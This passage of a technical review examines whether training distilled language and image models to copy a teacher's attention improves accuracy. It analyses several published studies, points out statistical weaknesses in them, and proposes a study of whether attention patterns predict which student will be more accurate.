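Arib and colleagues tested partly scrambled targets. Instead of discarding the teacher's attention to the solution, they moved it to positions in the problem, either in proportion to the attention those positions already received or shuffled at random. The 1.7B student scored 31.39% with the proportional version and 32.15% with the shuffled one. Both are below the 34.02% it scored when that attention was discarded, so the details of the target seem to matter somewhat. But the shuffled version still kept 3.1 of the 5.0 points that the discarding version gained over training without copying attention. The rest of the pattern stayed intact, so a completely scrambled target might do worse.

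Training on attention alone gave the 1.7B student 30.97%, about two points more than training on probabilities alone. Arib and colleagues repeated only the combined method with other seeds, and only at 4B, where the average varied by 0.14 points (one standard deviation). Some of the scores behind that figure don't match a whole number of correct answers. For example, twelve attempts at each of AIME's 30 problems make 360 answers, and 54.87% of 360 is 197.5. Either the team scored these runs differently or the table contains errors. In any case, the small spread doesn't show how much the baseline varies, or how much the results would change with other problems.

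### Gains on images and word problems

Li, Qu and colleagues (*Reinforced Attention Learning*, 2026) applied a similar loss to a 7B model that answers questions about images and videos, with a 32B model as its teacher. They too compared attention only in the last layer, averaged over heads. According to the paper's tables, adding the attention loss to ordinary distillation raised scores by an average of 1.5 points on seven video tests and 1.7 points on seven image tests. The score on an eighth image test, which uses a different scale, barely changed.

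On the image tests, the baseline of ordinary distillation again made the student worse, lowering its average by 1.1 points. The version with attention scored only 0.6 points above the original model. The paper reports no repeated runs or tests with scrambled targets.

Its main method doesn't use a teacher. It rewards or penalises the attention that accompanied the model's own answers:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_t\left[a\cdot D\left(A_t^{\text{new}},\,A_t^{\text{old}}\right)\right]$$

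Here a is positive for a better-than-average answer and negative for a worse one, and D is the distance between the model's attention now and when it wrote the answer. The method did better than reinforcement learning on the text alone on all eight image tests and six of the seven video tests. But after a good answer, the loss is lowest if the attention doesn't change at all, so in those cases the term works by limiting change, as a regulariser (a term that restrains training) does.

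Chen, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reasoning Capabilities in Small Models through Mixture-of-Layers Distillation with Stepwise Attention*, trained students much smaller than their teachers on written solutions. The students also had to match how much attention the teacher gave to the important words at each step of a solution. In arithmetic problems, these were the numbers, so if a step adds 5 and 3, the teacher might attend mainly to those two numbers. The method combines attention from all layers. It gives more weight to teacher layers where attention varies most between numbers, and it learns the weights of the student's layers.

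A GPT-2 student with 774 million parameters averaged 31.5% on five reasoning tests when trained to copy attention, and 29.2% when trained on the same solutions without the attention term. A 1.1-billion-parameter student averaged 42.2% with the term and 36.8% without it. The best alternative method, which used a different additional loss, scored 29.5% with the smaller student and 39.0% with the larger, 2.0 and 3.2 points below copying attention.

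The most informative experiments are those in which Chen and colleagues trained a smaller GPT-2 student by matching one teacher layer with one student layer at a time. Averaged over two arithmetic tests, the student's accuracy was 29.1% without the attention term. Matching teacher layer 13 with student layer 24 gave 30.5%, and switching to teacher layer 14 gave 35.5%. Combining all layers gave 37.5%. The choice of layer may matter a great deal, but some of the five-point difference between teacher layers 13 and 14 could be noise, since adjacent layers usually behave similarly. Accuracy on one of the tests is always a multiple of 0.5%, which suggests that it has only 200 problems.

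Students trained with any of the ten single-layer pairings did better than the student trained without an attention term. Many layers may contain useful information about which numbers matter, or any extra pressure to attend to numbers may help, whatever the teacher does. Training a student to attend equally to every number would distinguish these explanations, but the main experiments include neither that control nor a scrambled target. They also give a single score for each condition.

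In another experiment, a different model wrote the solutions, while the attention patterns still came from Llama 3 8B. Adding the attention term still raised the average on three tests from 36.4% to 39.3%. The patterns probably marked which numbers were relevant to each step, which any model that understood the text could do. They can't have shown the student how the model that wrote the solutions reasoned.

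Although LeaF, from *Learning to Focus* (2025), is often grouped with these methods, it uses gradients rather than attention weights to find input tokens that influence the student but not the teacher. It then trains the student with those tokens removed. An improvement suggests that the tokens were distracting, but it is not evidence about attention weights, which agreed only loosely with gradients in the experiments on recurrent networks.

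### Why the results disagree

Yamakoshi and colleagues offer two explanations for why their result differs from the earlier BERT studies. One is that a student smaller than its teacher may need help using its limited capacity well, while a student of the same size doesn't. This fits the results for TinyBERT and the small reasoning students. But the image students and the Qwen3 students were as large as their teachers, and both improved. Among the image models, the benefit grew with size. Size might still affect how much attention matching helps, but it can't explain the disagreement by itself.

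Their other explanation is that attention may matter more for meaning than for grammar. The type of task does seem to matter. In a short test sentence, the verb's subject is only a few words away, and ordinary next-word training gives plenty of practice at finding it. A long solution contains many earlier results, and using the wrong one can make the answer wrong. Running the same GPT-2 students on tasks that require finding a fact in a long passage would test this explanation while changing only the task.

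The choice of layers probably matters too. Yamakoshi and colleagues matched all 144 heads with equal weight. For the 1.7B student of Arib and colleagues, matching the last layer gave 34.0%, the last two 32.5% and the last three 31.0%. A student may be able to do the work of earlier layers equally well in another way, so forcing it to match them could use up training without improving the output. However, the image student improved even when it used the patterns of all 24 layers.

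The experiments also differ in what else the student could learn from. The image teacher had learned to reconstruct pictures, so it had no classifications for a student to copy. GPT-2's output probabilities contain its full prediction for every next word, and logit distillation used them effectively. When a student has such predictions to match, copying attention may add little because the student can learn where to attend from the predictions. This could explain why combining the two losses didn't help the GPT-2 students, but not why the attention loss did so little for students that had no logit loss.

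Regularisation seems to explain at least a large part of the recent language results. In two of the studies, distillation without attention made some students worse than before, and the attention term mostly repaired or prevented the damage. The partly shuffled target also kept much of its benefit. Regularisation is a poor explanation for the image results, because untrained or averaged patterns lowered accuracy. Copying attention therefore quite possibly works for different reasons in language and image models. Full scrambled-target experiments on language models would settle much of this, and would take little compute compared with the training that these papers already report.

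### What a gain would show about ordinary students

Suppose that a teacher scores 90%, an ordinary student 80%, and a student trained to copy the teacher's attention 84%. If training a student to copy scrambled patterns instead gives no improvement, the teacher's patterns were useful for training. This doesn't show that poor attention explains four points of the ten-point gap between the teacher and the ordinary student.

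Suppose a third student, trained with better output targets and no attention term, also scores 84%. By the same reasoning, poor targets would explain the same four-point difference. Two changes to training can fix the same weakness in different ways, so the success of one doesn't identify the cause. In the GPT-2 experiment, for example, logit-trained students came close to the teacher's accuracy although nothing in their loss required their attention heads to match the teacher's.

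The ordinary student's attention may also have been perfectly suited to its own values and feed-forward blocks. Training with the attention term changes all three together, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if only the original student's attention changed.

The image result comes closest to explaining a difference in accuracy. The student received only the attention patterns and learned the rest from scratch, so most of the benefit of pre-training on ImageNet can come through attention. But this explains why pre-training helps, not why one finished student is more accurate than another. The lack of a gain is also limited evidence, because a student may depend on its own attention for every answer and still learn nothing useful from the teacher's attention.

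A better test of ordinary students would begin by training many of them without an attention term and measuring how far each one's attention is from the teacher's. Researchers would then repeat each run from the same initial weights with the term added. If differences from the teacher's attention had been lowering accuracy, the students furthest from the teacher should generally gain the most accuracy. If all of them gain about the same amount, the term is probably helping for some other reason. Restricting the term to heads that ablation has shown to matter for the task would make the test more specific.

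## Can attention tell which of several students will be more accurate?

Developers who have distilled several students might hope to predict which will be most accurate by examining their attention. Attention could predict accuracy without causing it, but no published study seems to have tested whether it does so across a set of distilled students. The available evidence comes from other kinds of model, from studies of how closely students match their teachers' outputs, and from a score that Haskins and Adams calculated for three students.

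### What attention would have to add

Some properties of a student, such as its size, already predict its accuracy and may also affect its attention. Suppose a developer trains two students of each of three sizes and measures how similar each student's attention is to the teacher's.

| Students | Similarity to the teacher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two small ones | 0.60 and 0.64 | 51% and 49% |
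| Two medium ones | 0.70 and 0.74 | 61% and 59% |
| Two large ones | 0.80 and 0.84 | 71% and 69% |

Across all six students, the similarity of a student's attention to the teacher's correlates with accuracy at 0.94. But among students of the same size, the one whose attention is more like the teacher's is less accurate. A developer who already knew the students' sizes would therefore make a worse choice by also favoring similar attention.

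A fair test therefore has to include the other predictors. For student i with accuracy y_i, one could write

$$y_i=\beta_0+\beta_1\log N_i+\beta_2\log D_i+\beta_3W_i+\beta_4L_i+\gamma\,a_i+\varepsilon_i$$

where N is the number of parameters, D the amount of training text, W whether the student started from the teacher's weights, L its final training loss, a the measure of attention, and ε whatever remains. The claim is that γ differs from zero, and that including a gives better predictions for students that played no part in fitting the equation.

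Whether to include the loss in the equation depends on the purpose. If better attention lowers the loss, and the lower loss comes with higher accuracy, an equation that includes the loss will show little effect from attention, even though attention caused the improvement. Someone who only wants a useful predictor should include the loss, because developers already know it. Someone who wants to know whether attention matters should also fit the equation without the loss.

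### Concentrated attention

A common way to summarise an attention pattern is its entropy, which measures how widely a position spreads its attention:

$$H=-\sum_j\alpha_j\ln\alpha_j$$

The entropy is 0 when one token gets all the weight, and ln n when n tokens share it equally.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) compares attention entropy with the accuracy of individual steps in five open models. The correlations run from −0.68 to −0.74, so each model tended to be more accurate on steps where its attention was more concentrated. The paper interprets this as evidence that diluted attention causes errors. Text length could also explain some of the correlation, because entropy tends to rise as a text gets longer, and later steps may be harder for other reasons. For example, attention spread equally over 100 tokens has an entropy of 4.6, compared with 6.9 for 1,000 tokens.

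The same results show why a correlation within each model is little help in judging which model is better. Average entropy was 4.21 in Llama-3.3-70B and 3.87 in Llama-3.1-8B, so choosing the model with more concentrated attention would mean choosing the smaller one, which is generally much less accurate.

Studies that follow a model through training have a similar weakness. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) found that, in three training runs of a small language model, entropy often fell or levelled off after the model had reached 80% accuracy on new grammatical examples, too late to help predict that improvement. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tracked attention heads that seem to help with ambiguous words, along with the models' success on such words, in nine versions of the language model Pythia-14M at 154 points in training. The resulting 1,386 snapshots come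 from only nine independent runs, and almost everything about a model changes as it trains.

None of these models was a distilled student. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026), which also measured entropy, warns that low entropy does not show what a head attends to or mean better performance. For example, a head that gives all its weight to the first token has zero entropy but may be doing nothing.

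### A score for shared computation

Haskins and Adams propose an alignment score for how closely a student's computation on a task matches its teacher's. The score compares the output vectors of heads and feed-forward blocks, not their attention patterns, so it tests a broader claim than the one about attention. It is still the closest thing to a test of the attention claim on distilled models.

They first ablate each component and record how far the logit difference falls. Dividing by the largest fall in that model gives the component's influence I, which runs from 0 to 1. They then match each teacher component with the most similar student component of the same type. For heads, the similarity S is the cosine between their average activations. For feed-forward blocks, it is an average over the three main directions in which the activations vary. Several teacher components can have the same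 match. The score is

$$A=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(c_T,c_S)\in M}S(c_T,c_S)\left(1-\left|I_T(c_T)-I_S(c_S)\right|\right)$$

where M is the set of matched pairs, c_T is the teacher's component and c_S the student's. A pair with a similarity of 0.9 and influences of 0.8 and 0.3 contributes 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

This average counts every pair equally, so a student can lose everything the teacher uses for a task and its score will hardly drop. Suppose that three of GPT-2's 156 components have an influence of 1 in the teacher, but their matches in the student have an influence of 0. The other 153 pairs have no influence in either model, and every pair has a similarity of 0.95. The score is then 0.95 × 153/156, or 0.93, compared with 0.95 if the models had agreed on the three important components.

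Averaging the activations also loses information. In the earlier ablation example, a head wrote 11 for texts about women and 9 for texts about men. If a student's head wrote 9 for women and 11 for men, and both kinds of text were equally common, both heads would average 10 and be scored as identical.

The table shows all eight results for genuine teachers and students. The logit differences come from the averages and gaps that Haskins and Adams report.

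| Models | Task | Alignment | Teacher's logit difference | Student's logit difference | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Minitron Depth | Factual questions | 0.981 | 3.24 | 2.53 | 0.72 |
| Llama, Minitron Depth | Numbers | 0.978 | 4.18 | 4.87 | 0.69 |
| GPT-2, DistilGPT-2 | Numbers | 0.945 | 6.12 | 3.92 | 2.20 |
| GPT-2, DistilGPT-2 | Number words | 0.940 | 3.85 | −1.68 | 5.53 |
| GPT-2, DistilGPT-2 | Name completion | 0.918 | 3.16 | −0.54 | 3.70 |
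| BERT, DistilBERT | Numbers | 0.887 | 0.72 | −0.17 | 0.88 |
| BERT, DistilBERT | Name completion | 0.880 | 3.15 | 1.35 | 1.80 |
| BERT, DistilBERT | Number words | 0.841 | −0.08 | −0.73 | 0.66 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.07, whereas it would be close to −1 if high alignment went with small gaps. Eight results are too few to rule out a real relationship in either direction. If they were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.67 to 0.74, but they come from only three pairs of models. Gaps on different tasks also can't be compared directly, since a gap of 2 logits may be serious on one task and harmless on another.

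Comparing models only on the same task avoids part of that problem. In two of the five such comparisons, the better-aligned pair has the smaller gap. On name completion, GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 have a higher alignment score than BERT and DistilBERT (0.918 against 0.880), but DistilGPT-2 prefers the wrong name while DistilBERT prefers the right one.

The gap column also doesn't show which model did better. Minitron beat its teacher on numbers and lost to it on factual questions by almost the same amount, and its alignment was nearly the same in both cases. The student's own logit difference, used instead of the gap, has a rank correlation of 0.60 with alignment. This looks more promising, but with eight cases the correlation would have to reach 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level, and the Llama pair is also by far the largest of the three.

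Haskins and Adams would not regard any of this as a failure, because they argue that the score measures shared internal computation, which performance gaps don't reliably reflect. They cite BERT and DistilBERT, which score low on numbers despite a small performance gap, as one example. They also offer some evidence that the score responds to internal differences. When they added random noise to the student's activations, the score fell steadily and levelled off at about 0.2. The mismatched pair of GPT-2 and DistilBERT scored 0.765, lower than any genuine pair.

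They also recommend choosing the student with the highest alignment when several perform about equally well on a task, because it is less likely to rely on shortcuts that could fail on unfamiliar inputs. This implies that the student will be more accurate on those inputs. They haven't tested this prediction, and they couldn't with these models, because each teacher in the study has only one student.

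The score can change with the number of prompts, so a fair comparison needs the same number for every student. For GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 on numbers, the score was 0.945 with 384 prompts and 0.865 with 100. That difference is three times the gap between the pair's best and worst tasks. The formula also requires the teacher's and student's vectors to have the same length, so it can't be applied unchanged to students narrower than their teachers, such as the Width version of Minitron.

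### Students that don't match their teachers

The hope that similar attention predicts accuracy rests partly on the idea that a good student is a close copy. Researchers have tested this idea more thoroughly for outputs, where they call the closeness of the copy "fidelity". (This is a different matter from whether an explanation is faithful.)

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues trained image classifiers to match a teacher of the same size and architecture. With more training images, the student agreed with the teacher more often but became less accurate on new images. The student had been more accurate than its teacher, which is possible only if the two disagree, so copying the teacher more closely removed that advantage. When the teacher was a more accurate group of three networks, agreement and accuracy rose together, but the students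 that agreed with the teacher most weren't always the most accurate.

Agreement can also result from accuracy. Stanton and colleagues imagine three independently trained models that are right 55%, 75% and 95% of the time. The first can agree with the third on at most 60% of examples, while the second must agree with it on at least 70%. The second therefore looks like a better copy of the third than the first does, although neither was distilled from it. Stanton and colleagues suggest correcting for this by training another student on an independent teacher. If that student agrees with the first teacher as often as the original student does, the agreement comes from general accuracy, not from copying.

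Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, studied language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. On six sets of arithmetic problems, the rank correlation between a student's performance and its agreement with the teacher ranged from −0.63 to −0.09. The correlation between a student's performance and how closely the wording of its written solutions matched the teacher's ranged from −0.25 to 0.01.

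These results probably measure how much distillation improved each student, not how accurate it became. The paper reports a correlation of −0.66 between student size and "student performance" on the arithmetic tests, but its text describes this as a correlation with improvement. Larger students improved less because they were already good. So a small student could improve a lot, match its teacher poorly and still be less accurate than a larger one.

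*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports the opposite pattern. Across several datasets and amounts of training data, students that gained more from distillation also agreed more with the teacher, compared with students trained on the same data without a teacher. The teachers had the same architecture as their students, as in the first experiment by Stanton and colleagues, so the type of teacher can't by itself explain why the results differ. The amount of data may matter, because a student with few examples has more to gain from copying the teacher. If the value of matching the teacher's outputs depends this much on the setting, there is little reason to expect one rule for matching its attention.

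### Predictions from size and data

Researchers can predict a good deal about a student without looking inside it. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge and colleagues, 2025) estimates the student's loss on ordinary text from four quantities:

$$L_S\approx f(N_S,\,D_S,\,N_T,\,D_T)$$

Here N_S and N_T are the sizes of the student and teacher, D_S is the number of tokens used for distillation, and D_T is the number used to train the teacher. The formula includes no measure of attention.

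A larger teacher isn't always better. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) finds that the best teacher is about 2.5 times the student's size, which would be about 3.75 billion parameters for a student with 1.5 billion. But Ramesh and colleagues got the best results for a student of that size from a larger teacher, with 7 billion parameters, and a teacher with 14 billion did worse.

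*Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows how to test such predictions. It studies students that learn from the teacher's probabilities on text the students wrote themselves. It refits its formulas without the largest student, then without the largest teacher, and checks the predictions for the omitted models. Larger teachers are usually better, which makes it hard to tell whether size or quality matters, so the paper also includes distilled teachers whose performance differs from what their size would suggest. A study of attention needs similar exceptions, such as small students that attend very much like the teacher.

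These formulas miss some differences between students that attention might explain. With only those inputs, they would predict nearly the same result for Nvidia's Depth and Width students, which scored 24 points apart on GSM8K. But the number of layers would also distinguish the two, and counting layers is much easier than analysing attention.

### Students that differ only by chance

The best way to test whether attention helps predict accuracy is to compare students with the same size, data and training method, which are the usual predictors. These students still differ in their random seed, the number that determines their initial weights and the order of their training examples.

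Changing the random seed changes a model's attention considerably. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-style models of 26 designs, using 50 seeds for most designs and 5 for those the size of the smallest GPT-2. They matched each head in one model to the head with the most similar attention patterns in the same layer of another. In a model with eight layers, the best matches had an average similarity close to 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. Middle layers were the least stable across designs, and longer prompts made the matches worse. The residual stream varied much less than the heads.

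Much of the difference between two students' attention may therefore be chance variation with no effect on accuracy. If training the same student from two random seeds produces attention patterns with a similarity of 0.70, a similarity of 0.70 between student and teacher does not indicate that the student copied the teacher poorly. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) supports this with theory and experiments on bracket-matching tasks, where models can reach almost the lowest possible loss with many different attention patterns.

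However, attention sometimes predicts which of several equally good models will fail on new kinds of input. The best evidence is from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. Either of two rules gave the right answer for every training string. One required equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also required the brackets to be properly nested. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on strings of this kind. The researchers then tested them on strings such as "())(", which has equal numbers but isn't properly nested, and counted a model as accurate if it rejected them. In some cases, changing only the random seed changed this accuracy by more than 90 percentage points.

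Li and colleagues looked for heads whose attention at the end of a string distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from other positions. They searched using only the familiar kind of string. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the new strings. Of all the models that rejected more than half, 68% had such a head. In a second experiment with 79 models that turn statements into questions, the corresponding figures were 76% and 85%.

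Part of the 96% may reflect how common the nesting rule was, especially among two-layer models. But the relationship held separately for two and three layers, and Li and colleagues report that attention improved on predictions from the training settings alone and also worked on models left out of the fit. This is close to the evidence needed to show that attention predicts which student will be more accurate, although these were tiny, undistilled models on artificial tasks.

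Li and colleagues' ablation results show that attention heads can predict a model's behavior without explaining it. They forced every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens. This lowered accuracy on the new strings in models with one type of predictive head, as expected, but raised it in models with another type. Heads of the second type had been interfering with the rule whose use they predicted. Li and colleagues think these heads may be a side effect of learning the rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. In the experiment with questions, ablation made almost no difference.

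### How many students a study needs

With ten students, a correlation has to be above about 0.63 or below about -0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of ten students would detect it only about three times in ten. When it did, the estimate would be too high, because only estimates above about 0.63 would be significant.

Testing each attention head separately makes false positives more likely. DistilGPT-2 has 72 heads. If none of them were related to accuracy, an average of 3.6 would still pass the 5% test by chance, and if the tests were independent, there would be a 98% chance of at least one false positive. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by 72. With ten students, this raises the required correlation between a head's attention and accuracy to about 0.88.

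The table shows roughly how many students would give an 80% chance of detecting a real correlation.

| True correlation | One measure chosen in advance | 72 heads, with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 | 190 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 62 |
| 0.7 | 13 | 27 |

These numbers apply only if the students are independent. Ten checkpoints from one training run don't count as ten students, and neither do ten tasks given to the same student.

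Statistical significance also depends on a sensible alternative for comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study that apparently found responses to social scenes in a dead fish. The paper notes that common interpretability methods can produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights, and argues that researchers should test each finding against explicit alternatives. For a claim about attention and accuracy, the obvious alternative explanations are model size, training loss and chance.

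### A study that could settle the question

One possible design has 180 students of a single teacher: three sizes, two amounts of training text, and two kinds of starting weights (random or copied from the teacher), with 15 seeds for each of the 12 combinations. Including every combination would let the study separate the effects of size, amount of text, and starting weights. Students within a combination would differ only by seed, so the training settings couldn't explain any successful prediction of which would be more accurate. Starting with small models would limit the computing needed, since Li and colleagues trained all their bracket models with the equivalent of about 25 hours on a single modern graphics processor.

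Researchers should choose one measure of attention before they see any accuracy scores. Similarity to the teacher is a reasonable choice if they leave out the first token, which often acts as an attention sink, and match each student head to the most similar teacher head. They should also measure each student's similarity to a second, independently trained teacher. If that similarity predicts accuracy just as well, accurate models tend to attend alike, and resemblance to the student's own teacher has no special value.

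They would next fit the earlier equation with and without attention, and compare the two versions on students left out of the fit. Leaving out random students would be too easy a test, because each would have near copies among the rest. It would be better to leave out a whole combination at a time, and then all students of the largest size. One measure of the improvement is

$$G=1-\frac{\sum_i(y_i-\hat y_i^{\text{with}})^2}{\sum_i(y_i-\hat y_i^{\text{without}})^2}$$

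where ŷ is the predicted accuracy and the sums run over the students left out. If attention reduced the typical error from 2.0 points to 1.6, G would be 1 − (1.6/2.0)² = 0.36. A value of zero or less would mean that attention didn't help.

Two comparisons would guard against a misleading result. The researchers could repeatedly shuffle the attention measurements among students of the same combination and check that the real G is higher than nearly all the values from shuffled data. They could also replace attention with the similarity of the residual streams, measured by CKA. If that predicts accuracy equally well, developers have no reason to prefer attention, especially since heads vary more between seeds.

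The accuracy tests should include both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. On familiar inputs, students that differ only by seed may score so similarly that there is no meaningful difference to predict. The results with brackets suggest that attention is more likely to predict accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, where Haskins and Adams also expect alignment to matter.

If attention did predict accuracy, an intervention could show whether it was a cause. Researchers could take a less accurate student and, in the heads that best predicted accuracy, replace its attention patterns with those of a more accurate student on the same text. This would work best with students that started from the same copied weights, because their heads are more likely to correspond. The new patterns might not fit the student's existing value vectors, so researchers should then train it briefly with those patterns fixed. They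 should give a comparison student the same training, but with patterns replaced in an equal number of other heads from the same layers.

If the fitted equation links a rise of 0.1 in similarity to 2 points of accuracy, and the replacement raises similarity by 0.1, accuracy should rise by about 2 points more than in the comparison student. If it does, differences in attention explain at least some of the differences in accuracy between these students. If accuracy stays the same or falls, attention is only a marker of accuracy rather than a cause. Developers could still use it to choose between students trained in the same way, but they shouldn't train students to improve it. Haskins and Adams suggest adding their alignment score to the distillation loss, but if the score is only a marker, this could raise it without changing accuracy.
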